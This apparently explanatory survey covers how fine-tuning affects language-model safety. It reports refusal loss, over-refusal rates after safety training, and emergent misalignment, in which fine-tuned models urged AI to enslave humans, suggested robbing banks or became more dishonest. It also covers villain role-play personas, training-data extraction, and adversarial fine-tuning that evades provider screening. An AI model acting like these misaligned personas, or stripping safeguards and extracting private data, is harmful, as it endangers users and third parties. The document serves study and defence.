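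The choice of test can even reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning weakened a model's safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models on harmless tasks and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts from several collections. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one collection and less safe on another. The same training lowered Qwen-3-4B's harmfulness rate from a high 27.0% to 8.5%, so harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken safety.

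Some of the apparent damage to safety training comes from errors in measurement. After Qwen-3-4B was fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice science questions, it also began to answer safety questions with single letters. Llama Guard 3, the model that graded the answers, classed many of these as unsafe, and the recorded harmfulness rate rose to 48.7%, although a reply of "B" to a request for help with fraud poses little danger. Searching for refusal phrases is also unreliable. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this method misses refusals by fine-tuned models, and misses more for some models than others, because their writing style has changed.

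These problems may explain part of a disagreement about longer training. Zhang and colleagues found that harm kept rising with more passes through the data, and Fraser and colleagues found that it kept rising or levelled off. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Fraser's study, found that harm generally rose over the first two passes and then declined. In the two 8-billion-weight models, it ended at about its starting level. Fraser's team counted requests that the model fulfilled, whereas Vishnubhotla's team mainly counted answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful. A model can fulfil a request badly or harmlessly, and in the smallest Llama model compliance sometimes rose while measured harm fell.

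That explanation does not account for the results of Zhang and colleagues, who also used a classifier to judge harm. Their training settings and test questions differed, and either difference might be responsible. For now, a customer cannot safely assume that longer training will either restore refusals or remove them.

### Adding safety examples

The most direct remedy is for the customer to add harmful requests to the training data with refusals as the desired answers, so that the loss also rewards refusing. In the 2023 tests, Qi and colleagues mixed such examples into Alpaca and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo again. The harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 safety examples and to 19.7% with 500, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%. Even the best of these results reversed less than half of the increase from the original model's rate of 5.5%.

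*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a more encouraging rule of thumb from earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Bianchi's team started from a model without safety training, so their result shows that a developer can install basic refusals with few examples. It doesn't show that the same approach would restore the more thorough safety training of a commercial model. *DataRx* (2026) found that a few good safety examples helped considerably, but adding more sometimes made attacks succeed more often. It suggests that a model trained on a narrow set of examples may learn those particular risks without learning the wider boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

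Safety fine-tuning can also cause over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. A veterinary model that will not say how much chocolate could kill a dog is less useful and possibly less safe. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured over-refusal in an 8-billion-parameter model. After training only on harmful prompts, the model refused 32–36% of plain harmless requests. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts reduced this to 14–17% but raised the success rate of attacks from 2.1–3.1% to 5.1–7.9%. That seems a good tradeoff for most businesses, though refusing one in seven harmless requests is still a lot.

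Small developers can easily get the data mixture wrong. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers added many refusal examples without adding general material. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. They later settled on 40% general data, although the scores at 30%, 40% and 50% were too close for their small test to separate. The wording of the safety examples also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that, in sets of 256 to 2,048 examples, those that give only the reasons for declining cause fewer false refusals than those with a standard refusal statement.

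### Constraining the update

A customer can also limit how far training moves the model. The 2024 proposal by Qi and colleagues follows directly from their finding about opening tokens. For each example, it replaces the ordinary loss with

$$-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

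and averages the result over the data. The fraction compares the new model's probability for the desired token with the original model's, and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the formula holds the two together at position $t$. When $\beta_t$ is very small, training proceeds almost as usual. When it is larger, the pressure to make a token more likely weakens as the new probability climbs above the old one. For example, once a token's probability has doubled, the pressure drops to 40% of its ordinary strength if $\beta_t$ is 2, but only to 97% if it is 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The opening of the answer therefore stays close to the original while the remainder can adapt.

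The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose harmfulness rate before fine-tuning was 1.5%. The task scores use different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Harmless task | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, constrained training | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
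| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

For summaries and database queries, the constraint prevented most of the damage with little loss of performance. In maths, where ordinary training had done little harm, it lowered accuracy by more than four points.

The benefit shrinks with longer training. When Zhang and colleagues applied a defence from the same 2024 work to Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness rate after five passes through the code data was 10.8% instead of 28.5%, but after 20 passes it was 25.0%. They compared this defence with their own method, which removes the parts of each update that conflict with safety. They report that their method recovers nearly all of the original safety, but other teams would need to check this.

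Many customers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, often less than 1% of the total. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found valid LoRA adapter files for 49,982 of the roughly 835,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. LoRA is cheaper than retraining the whole model, but using it does not by itself preserve a model's refusals, and several of the losses described above occurred in models fine-tuned this way.

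A variant, SafeLoRA, compares the weights of the base and safety-trained versions to find the directions associated with safety, and moves the customer's update toward those directions wherever it strays too far from them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that how well this worked depended heavily on the model and on what the customer chose to maximise. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths, ordinary LoRA gave 68.5% accuracy and a harmfulness rate of 6.9%. The most accurate SafeLoRA version more than halved the harmfulness rate, to 3.2%, and still scored 67.8% for accuracy. The safest version reduced harmfulness only slightly further, to 2.5%, and its accuracy fell to 49.7%. Qwen-3-4B improved on both measures. On science questions, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Qwen-3-8B was less accurate than the ordinary LoRA version, and its harmfulness rate was higher, at 9.7% compared with 5.7%.

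Researchers disagree about whether customers must give up some safety for better performance. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, argue on theoretical grounds that customers can have only so much of both, and that the limits depend partly on how similar the customer's data is to the safety data. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes most of the loss of safety to poor training settings. Better settings reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without hurting task performance or requiring extra safety data.

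The second view is more useful to a customer, because training settings are the easiest thing to change. However, its figures come from keyword matching, and the 5% it reports is still above zero. The two views also conflict less than they appear to. Poor settings can reduce safety without improving performance, as the better Qwen results suggest, and a trade-off may still remain after a customer has fixed them.

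### Testing again after fine-tuning

None of these remedies is reliable enough to replace a new safety test. The customer should run the same test on the original model and the fine-tuned one, because a harmfulness rate of 7% after fine-tuning is a deterioration if the original scored 1% but an improvement if it scored 27%. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, uses several benchmarks because a single one is an unreliable summary of safety. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* provides a reasonable example of such a test, with 420 harmful prompts, 350 harmless ones to detect over-refusal, and a judge from a different model family.

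That study also repeated its training with five seeds, which researchers need to do to compare methods. A veterinary practice deploying one model has the simpler task of testing that model several times, with the generation settings its clients will get, and again whenever it retrains the model. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because an automatic judge might misread single-letter replies.

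*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues that training should limit how often safety gets worse, because a good average can hide individual failures. Test reports should likewise list results by category, because the 2023 models deteriorated unevenly across categories.

The refusal rate also doesn't measure how harmful the remaining answers are. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and found that it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before, probably because OpenAI had added its own protections. But one fine-tuned version generated a threat to kill someone for voting, unlike anything they had seen from the original model.

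## What a model learns from a personal corpus

Fine-tuning on the text of one person or fictional character can give a model a character of its own, which may show up in answers on subjects the text never mentions. It can also store some of the text's facts in the weights, where a stranger may later recover them. Memorised facts can harm people who have never heard of the model, while a change of character mainly affects its users.

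### Narrow training, broad effects

The research on character began with a 2025 study in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. Nature Asia, summarising the version that *Nature* later published, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. Unexpectedly, the fine-tuned model also gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original never did. Some of its answers to philosophical questions proposed that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on bad behaviour in one narrow area produces bad behaviour in many others.

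In one of the team's control experiments, the answers still contained insecure code, but the requests explained that the user needed it for a computer security class, so providing it no longer deceived the user. The broad misalignment did not appear, which suggests that the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause it.

An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* cautions that the 20% figure comes from a small set of questions, and that the researchers caused the failure through training rather than seeing it arise spontaneously in the chatbots most people use. The rate also varies widely between models. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reports 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and quotes Josep Curto, who directs a master's course in business intelligence, saying that small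 models barely change. Later results don't fit his claim about size well. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured rates of 17% to 35% in four models with 7 to 27 billion weights, using subtly harmful advice instead of code. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured only 6% in a model with 70 billion weights.

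Emergent misalignment is also different from the loss of refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports producing it by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. It appeared about as strongly in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and which so had no refusals to lose. A model without refusals will help a fraudster who asks, whereas the model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who had only asked for ways to make money quickly.

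Betley's team then tested data that looks more like a personal corpus. They fine-tuned a model on outdated names for bird species, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by citing the electric telegraph as a recent invention. In another experiment, they used 90 harmless biographical details that together matched Adolf Hitler, although no single detail identified him. The model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. The team called such effects weird generalization. The biographical result is more worrying for a customer, because someone checking the data line by line would have found nothing to remove.

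People are not good at predicting these side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training text but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. When machine-learning researchers tried to predict a behaviour that each of 64 datasets would induce, they were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have been right in 50%. A leading language model was right in 86%. The team searched for surprising datasets, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. But the paper cites a case from ordinary product development, in which Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills had made its deployed model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

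### Role-play and safety

Companies that sell chatbot companions and game characters deliberately fine-tune models on characters. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on a different character, and tested them with 520 harmful requests. The original model refused 98.5% of the requests, and the fine-tuned versions refused 74.8% on average.

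Refusal rates varied widely around the average. The version trained on Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5% of the requests, and the version trained on Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking version refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine version 94.0%. Even the well-behaved characters were somewhat less safe than the original model, which is consistent with fine-tuning generally weakening refusals, but the villains were much less safe. Training on a pleasant character did not guarantee safety either, since the version based on the panda hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, after whom the paper is named, justified harmful actions in his usual playful tone.

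Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy on three models and ten of the characters. Their method looks for training examples that seem risky for each character, and keeps the model's answers to those examples close to the original model's. The table gives the average refusal rate over three collections of harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary role-play training | Training adapted to the character |
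|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The adapted training recovered more than half of the lost refusals in each model, and role-play scores were about as good as with ordinary training. Another defence, which acts as the model generates its answer, kept Llama's refusals at 94.5% but lost more than half of the improvement in role-play. None of the models had more than 9 billion weights, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how well their method would work on larger ones.

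A model can convincingly adopt a character's identity with little change in what it treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers for each of 15 historical characters, including Darwin. The models gave the character's identity in 98.4% of answers to questions such as where they were born. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that scores whether a model treats a statement as true, based on the model's internal activity. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, scores for false claims that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the models maintained such claims 14% of the time. In emergently misaligned models, by contrast, scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the models maintained false claims 56% of the time.

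This comparison is a little uneven, because claims about the aether and claims about atrocities differ in more than the training behind them. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may detect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary role-play training mostly changes what a model says. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a Qwen model fine-tuned on old astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Premodern styles of explanation rose from about 31% to 65% of its output, but explicit claims that the Sun goes round the Earth rose only from about 8% to 14–16%.

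### Why a character might spread

The leading explanation is the persona selection model, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises. A language model learns to simulate many kinds of character from the text it is first trained on. Later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. Code that secretly harms its users is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a competent assistant, so when someone fine-tunes the model on such code, making that character more prominent is an easy way to reduce the loss. The character has its own opinions about humanity and gives its own marriage advice, so the model's behaviour changes in those areas as well as in programming.

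Wang and colleagues found direct support for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features, to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. The most important one, which they named the toxic persona feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly.

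Vetter and colleagues repeated the experiment on four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than any of the fine-tuning produced. Strengthening random features had almost no effect. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and a lot of sarcasm. The models' training text is not public, so these documents show only the kind of material that may have taught the models such characters.

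But the explanation has gaps. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened the features they had picked out as promising, only a fifth caused misalignment. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character will account for all of the model's behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful training also damages the model's general ability to portray characters, and that part of the bad behaviour comes from this damage rather than from adopting a villain's character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses work by Su and colleagues in which data written in a bad character's voice caused stronger and more general misalignment than data that was merely wrong. This result favours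 the character explanation, although Su's team acknowledges that other factors may be involved.

The form of the data also matters, which is the most important limit for anyone with a box of diaries. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the villainous web documents themselves, misalignment never exceeded 4.6%, and nearly a third of the answers from the model that reached that rate were incoherent. When they used questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material, the rate reached about 10%, with few incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues found less than 1% misalignment from human-written data, including bad data, after excluding models that had become incoherent. Nobody yet knows whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style causes the difference. The form of the data may also help explain why lists of bird names changed the century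 a model seemed to come from, while old astronomy books mostly changed its style.

### A reading of Magnetron

The persona selection model might explain the behavior of Rizzotto's microwave. He estimated that a tenth of Magnetron's life story concerned the First World War. If he fine-tuned GPT-3 on it, those pages might have made a bitter, violent character more prominent, with attitudes that Rizzotto never wrote. The best support for this is the output praising Hitler. An English gentleman who fought in the trenches has no obvious reason to admire Hitler, so something beyond the biography seems to have shaped that reply.

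This reading is plausible but unproven. It is unclear whether Rizzotto fine-tuned the model at all, and a base model trained on web text, such as the original GPT-3, could produce praise of Hitler without being given a biography. The persona studies also concern chat models, in which a bad character displaces a trained assistant persona that a base model lacks.

It is also hard to conclude much from the one-tenth figure. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in different proportions and found that misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. A tenth falls between 5% and 25%, but a soldier's memories of dead comrades are not comparable to malicious advice. Rizzotto also wrote the story himself, and human-written text has triggered misalignment only weakly in experiments so far. If his text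 did shape the character, the abandonment in the story may have mattered as much as the war.

### How training text comes back out

Memorisation happens because fine-tuning makes the training text more probable, including any private sentences in it. Suppose a diary contains a 20-token sentence about a friend's illness. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5 given the earlier ones, it will produce the whole sentence about once in a million attempts. If training raises that probability to 0.95, the model will do so in about 36% of attempts.

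An outsider can exploit this without access to the weights or the diary. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) describes the usual test, in which researchers can only send text to the model and read what it generates. They count a passage as extractable if some opening text makes the model produce it with high probability. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points out that text missing from the model's most likely answer may still appear in repeated attempts. A sentence with a 1% chance of appearing in any one reply has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred replies.

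In a classic 2021 study, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested what GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had memorised from its original training data. They generated text from the model, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were in the training data. Some of these included people's names and contact details. Fine-tuned models leak personal information at even higher rates, according to *TRAP* (2026), which studies privacy in models trained on student essays, job applications and clinical reports.

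Leakage rates vary, so a diarist cannot apply a single rate to her own model. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* found that models fine-tuned with LoRA strongly resisted extraction, even under a generous definition of memorisation. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that rates differed between languages and model designs. Before any fine-tuning, its larger models, with 8 to 12 billion weights, revealed more personal details than its smaller ones, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number.

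Some measurements of memorisation may also be too high. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) mentions the objection that a prompt can contain cues to the answer. For example, a model given a man's full name and his employer's web address may guess his email address without having memorised it. Averages can also understate the risk to particular people. *TRAP* cites an audit of medical-imaging models in which an attacker trying to tell whose scans were in the training data did barely better than chance overall, but succeeded almost perfectly for some patients. Those patients disproportionately came from under-represented groups.

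### The other people in the diary

A personal corpus is rarely about only one person. Other people wrote roughly half of a message archive, and a diary records quarrels, illnesses and affairs that also involve someone else. The owner can agree to train a model on her own life, but her sister, who once texted her about a miscarriage, has not agreed and probably doesn't know the model exists.

A model can learn personal details from the sister's messages even if they are left out of the answers it is trained to imitate. A natural way to turn a chat history into training data is to use the messages the owner received as requests and her replies as answers, which puts the sister's messages in the inputs. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* studied personal details that occurred only in the inputs and found that fine-tuned models still became more confident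 in predicting them. The owner's replies may also repeat what her sister told her.

The harm depends on who can use the model. If a woman runs it only on her own laptop, it reveals little that she did not already know. If she posts the weights so that friends can talk to her imitation, anyone who downloads them can question the model for as long as they like, and she can't remove one person's secrets from the copies. Even on a private service, a visitor can ask the imitation what her sister is like without any technical skill. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the amount of text a model repeats word for word does not necessarily predict what people can learn by asking ordinary questions. An owner who checks only for copied sentences could therefore miss a leak.

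### Removing identifiers and duplicates

The easiest precaution is to clean the corpus before training. Software can find and delete names, addresses and identification numbers, and *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* reports that this reduces leakage but does not necessarily end it. Readers and language models can also infer identities from context. Removing a name does little to hide the identity of "my sister, who runs the only bakery in the village". Personal text is full of such clues, and they often make the model's imitation convincing, so thorough cleaning removes some of what the owner wanted.

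Removing duplicates can reduce memorisation with relatively few drawbacks. Email threads repeatedly quote earlier messages, and families forward the same news to many people. Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that a passage occurring ten times in the training data appeared in a model's output about a thousand times as often as one occurring once. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* accordingly lists repetition among the strongest influences on memorisation.

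*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, by contrast, found that frequency was a poor predictor of which personal details leaked. The results may differ because Kandpal's team counted exact copies of a passage, whereas a name can occur in many different sentences, and the model may never learn to connect it with the tester's prompt. Removing duplicates is worth doing either way, but a secret that the owner wrote down only once may still leak.

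### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that the trained model be nearly the same whether or not any one record was in the data. Formally, a random training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible results,

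$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Apart from that allowance, including a record can multiply a probability by up to about 1.11 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$, and nearly 3,000 when $\varepsilon = 8$. The guarantee holds against any attack, including ones not yet invented, but it weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows.

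Differentially private training caps the influence of each example on every update of the weights and adds random noise, so that no single example leaves a clear trace. The noise also hides some of what the customer wants the model to learn. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu et al., 2021) compared private and ordinary training on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 87.8% with $\varepsilon = 6.7$. In a test of writing sentences from structured data, a standard score of similarity to human-written text fell from 48.1 to 43.8 for the largest model. These losses are modest, but the privacy guarantee was fairly weak and the datasets were large. The loss would probably be greater for a diary with a few thousand entries, because the noise would average out over far fewer examples.

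The protection also depends on what counts as a record. If the software treats each message as a record, it protects single messages, but a friend who sent 200 messages appears in 200 records. The values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so a strict 0.1 per message becomes 20 for the friend, which guarantees practically nothing. Lukas and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with protection for individual sentences still leaked about 3% of the personal details in their data. A stricter version treats everything from one person as a single record. This could protect the friend, but applying it to the owner too would defeat the purpose, because the model is supposed to depend heavily on her data.

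*TRAP* reports that its own defence lowers the worst leakage with little loss of quality, in models of up to 8 billion weights. That is promising for small projects, but other researchers would need to confirm it, and a defence that works against known attacks may not hold against new ones.

### Retrieval instead of training

With retrieval, the diary stays in a document store, so it is not memorised in the model's weights. If the sister objects, the owner can delete her messages the same day, whereas a fine-tuned model would normally need retraining without them. The owner can also set different permissions for different visitors in the store, but not in the weights.

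Retrieval alone does not keep documents private. Any passage that reaches the prompt can appear word for word in the reply, so an outsider who asks the right question can get it without the effort of extraction. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider also receives the passages. The owner therefore has to decide who may see each document before the software looks it up, because leaving a secret out of the prompt is much more reliable than instructing the model to keep it.

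The main loss is a weaker imitation. In tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, a model given only a detailed prompt stated the character's identity every time, but its answers to open-ended questions scored 59 out of 100 for being in character, compared with 87 after fine-tuning. An owner who wants a closer likeness could fine-tune on a small selection of her own writing that contains nobody else's secrets, and leave the facts in the store. She would still need to test the model for changes in character, because harmless details in the training text can have effects that people reading it fail to predict.

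## Fine-tuning through a provider's API

A provider that fine-tunes a model on its own servers can inspect the customer's text before training, test the model afterwards and monitor how people use it. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, both describe such checks in their documentation. Neither company can rely on price to deter misuse. In tests that Stanford HAI describes, overriding many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards cost $0.20 in fees.

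### Checks before and after training

Suppose the veterinary practice wants to fine-tune a model on its 3,000 past replies. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and would turn the practice away unless it had recently used a fine-tuned model. Microsoft requires a cloud subscription and a suitable role in the account. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, staff with an ordinary user role may train a model, but only an owner may make it available for use. These roles help a business control its employees, but Microsoft learns little from them about what the business intends.

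Microsoft and OpenAI both screen the training text. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the text exceeds a set severity level, the job fails before training starts, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and isn't charged. OpenAI publishes less about its screening, but a customer quoted its rejection message in a forum post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. According to the message, the file may contain too many examples that violate OpenAI's policies, or it may be meant to produce outputs that would violate them. The customer had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them, so OpenAI seems to hold training data to a different standard from ordinary text.

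Screening also blocks some honest customers. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after a fine-tuning job failed over violent examples. Her organisation needed those examples to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It already had permission to change the filters on a deployed model, but Microsoft does not let customers change the thresholds for fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, an OpenAI customer with apparently harmless data complained that the company had never explained what triggers a rejection. A fuller explanation would help such customers, but it would also help people trying to get harmful data through.

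Rizzotto's life story for Magnetron might fail such a screen today because it includes war memories, although writing a war memoir is not dangerous.

Judging training examples one at a time cannot catch every harmful dataset, so OpenAI and Microsoft also test the finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 test categories, including threats, propaganda, self-harm and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and checks them against the same four categories it uses for the training data. If a customer pauses training of an OpenAI model on Microsoft's service, the partly trained version must also go through a safety evaluation before anyone can deploy it.

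Microsoft's four categories do not include fraud or malware, which were among the areas where safety was weaker after harmless fine-tuning in the 2023 tests by Qi and colleagues. Microsoft's description covers only GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, so the company may have widened the test for newer ones. OpenAI's category for illicit acts should cover both fraud and malware. However, both companies describe fixed thresholds rather than a comparison with the original model, so a model could become considerably less safe and still pass. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

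Models fine-tuned on the same data can also get different results on the provider's safety test. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated a GPT-4.1 mini job with the same dataset, seed and settings. The earlier model had passed OpenAI's test, but the new one failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. This suggests that the fault was in the test, which a customer with only one result could not have discovered.

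### Monitoring and loss of access

A provider can still intervene once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk level gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. A business can give each of its users a code so that OpenAI can block one offender without blocking everyone. These individual blocks currently apply to suspicious biological or chemical activity. OpenAI cannot reverse them, so a mistaken block could harm the person affected.

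It is unclear how much of this monitoring applies to fine-tuned models. The GPT-4.1 models that OpenAI's customers can fine-tune are older than GPT-5, and the description of the monitoring does not mention them. OpenAI stated in an earlier version of the same page that it ran safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but this may refer only to the test after training. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends a free moderation tool for checking a model's output, but customers have to choose to use it, as with the content filter of 2022.

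The provider can also retire the underlying model, which disables every fine-tuned version on the same day, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem with it. Companies normally retire models for commercial reasons.

### Auditing agents

The checks described so far examine the data and the model separately. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) combines them in an auditing agent, a language model with tools for investigating a fine-tuning job. The agent can read the training examples, obtain a summary of the whole dataset, question the original and fine-tuned models side by side, and run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments. It can use what it finds in the data to decide what to ask the models. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider chooses the score at which to hold a model back.

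The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent and tested it on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were malicious and reproduced attacks from earlier research. The other five were harmless, including one trained on Kashmiri text. Basic moderation of the training data had detected none of the attacks. The agent audited each model 20 times. With all its tools and a threshold of 9, it flagged the malicious models in 56.2% of their audits and the harmless ones in 1%. It caught every attack in at least one audit.

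Looking at the data and the models together accounts for much of this. At the same false-alarm rate, the agent detected 23.1% when it could only read the dataset and 19.4% when it could only run the standard set of harmful requests. But more tools did not always help. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the agent with every tool detected only 6.2%, while a version with fewer tools detected 45.3%. The extra tools also made it better at finding faults in harmless models, some of which then received very high scores.

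Some of the false alarms were partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful or coherent. Another harmless model was trained on insecure code written for teaching, which someone could misuse. Egler and colleagues counted a flag on either model as an error because nobody had trained it for a malicious purpose. The veterinary practice, though, would welcome a warning that its model had stopped refusing some harmful requests, as long as the provider did not treat the practice as a criminal.

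### Why most flagged jobs would be honest

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to a much larger group of customers than the detection rate does. If $p$ is the share of jobs that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged jobs that are malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 fine-tuning jobs is malicious. Out of 100,000 jobs, the agent would flag about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 5% of the flagged jobs would be malicious. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of malicious jobs.

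| Malicious jobs | Malicious jobs flagged, per 100,000 jobs | Honest jobs flagged, per 100,000 jobs | Share of flagged jobs that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 562 | 990 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

In the middle case, a provider that closed the account behind every flagged job would therefore be wrong about 19 times in 20. It would be more sensible to have a person review the job or to ask the customer to explain the data. Reviewers would find more than half of the malicious jobs by checking about 1,055 of every 100,000 jobs, which seems manageable for a large company.

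The false-alarm rate is quite uncertain. The 1% figure represents one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five harmless models. Real customers submit far more varied data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the agent detected 60.1% of the attacks. If that were the true rate, only about 1% of flagged jobs would be malicious in the middle case.

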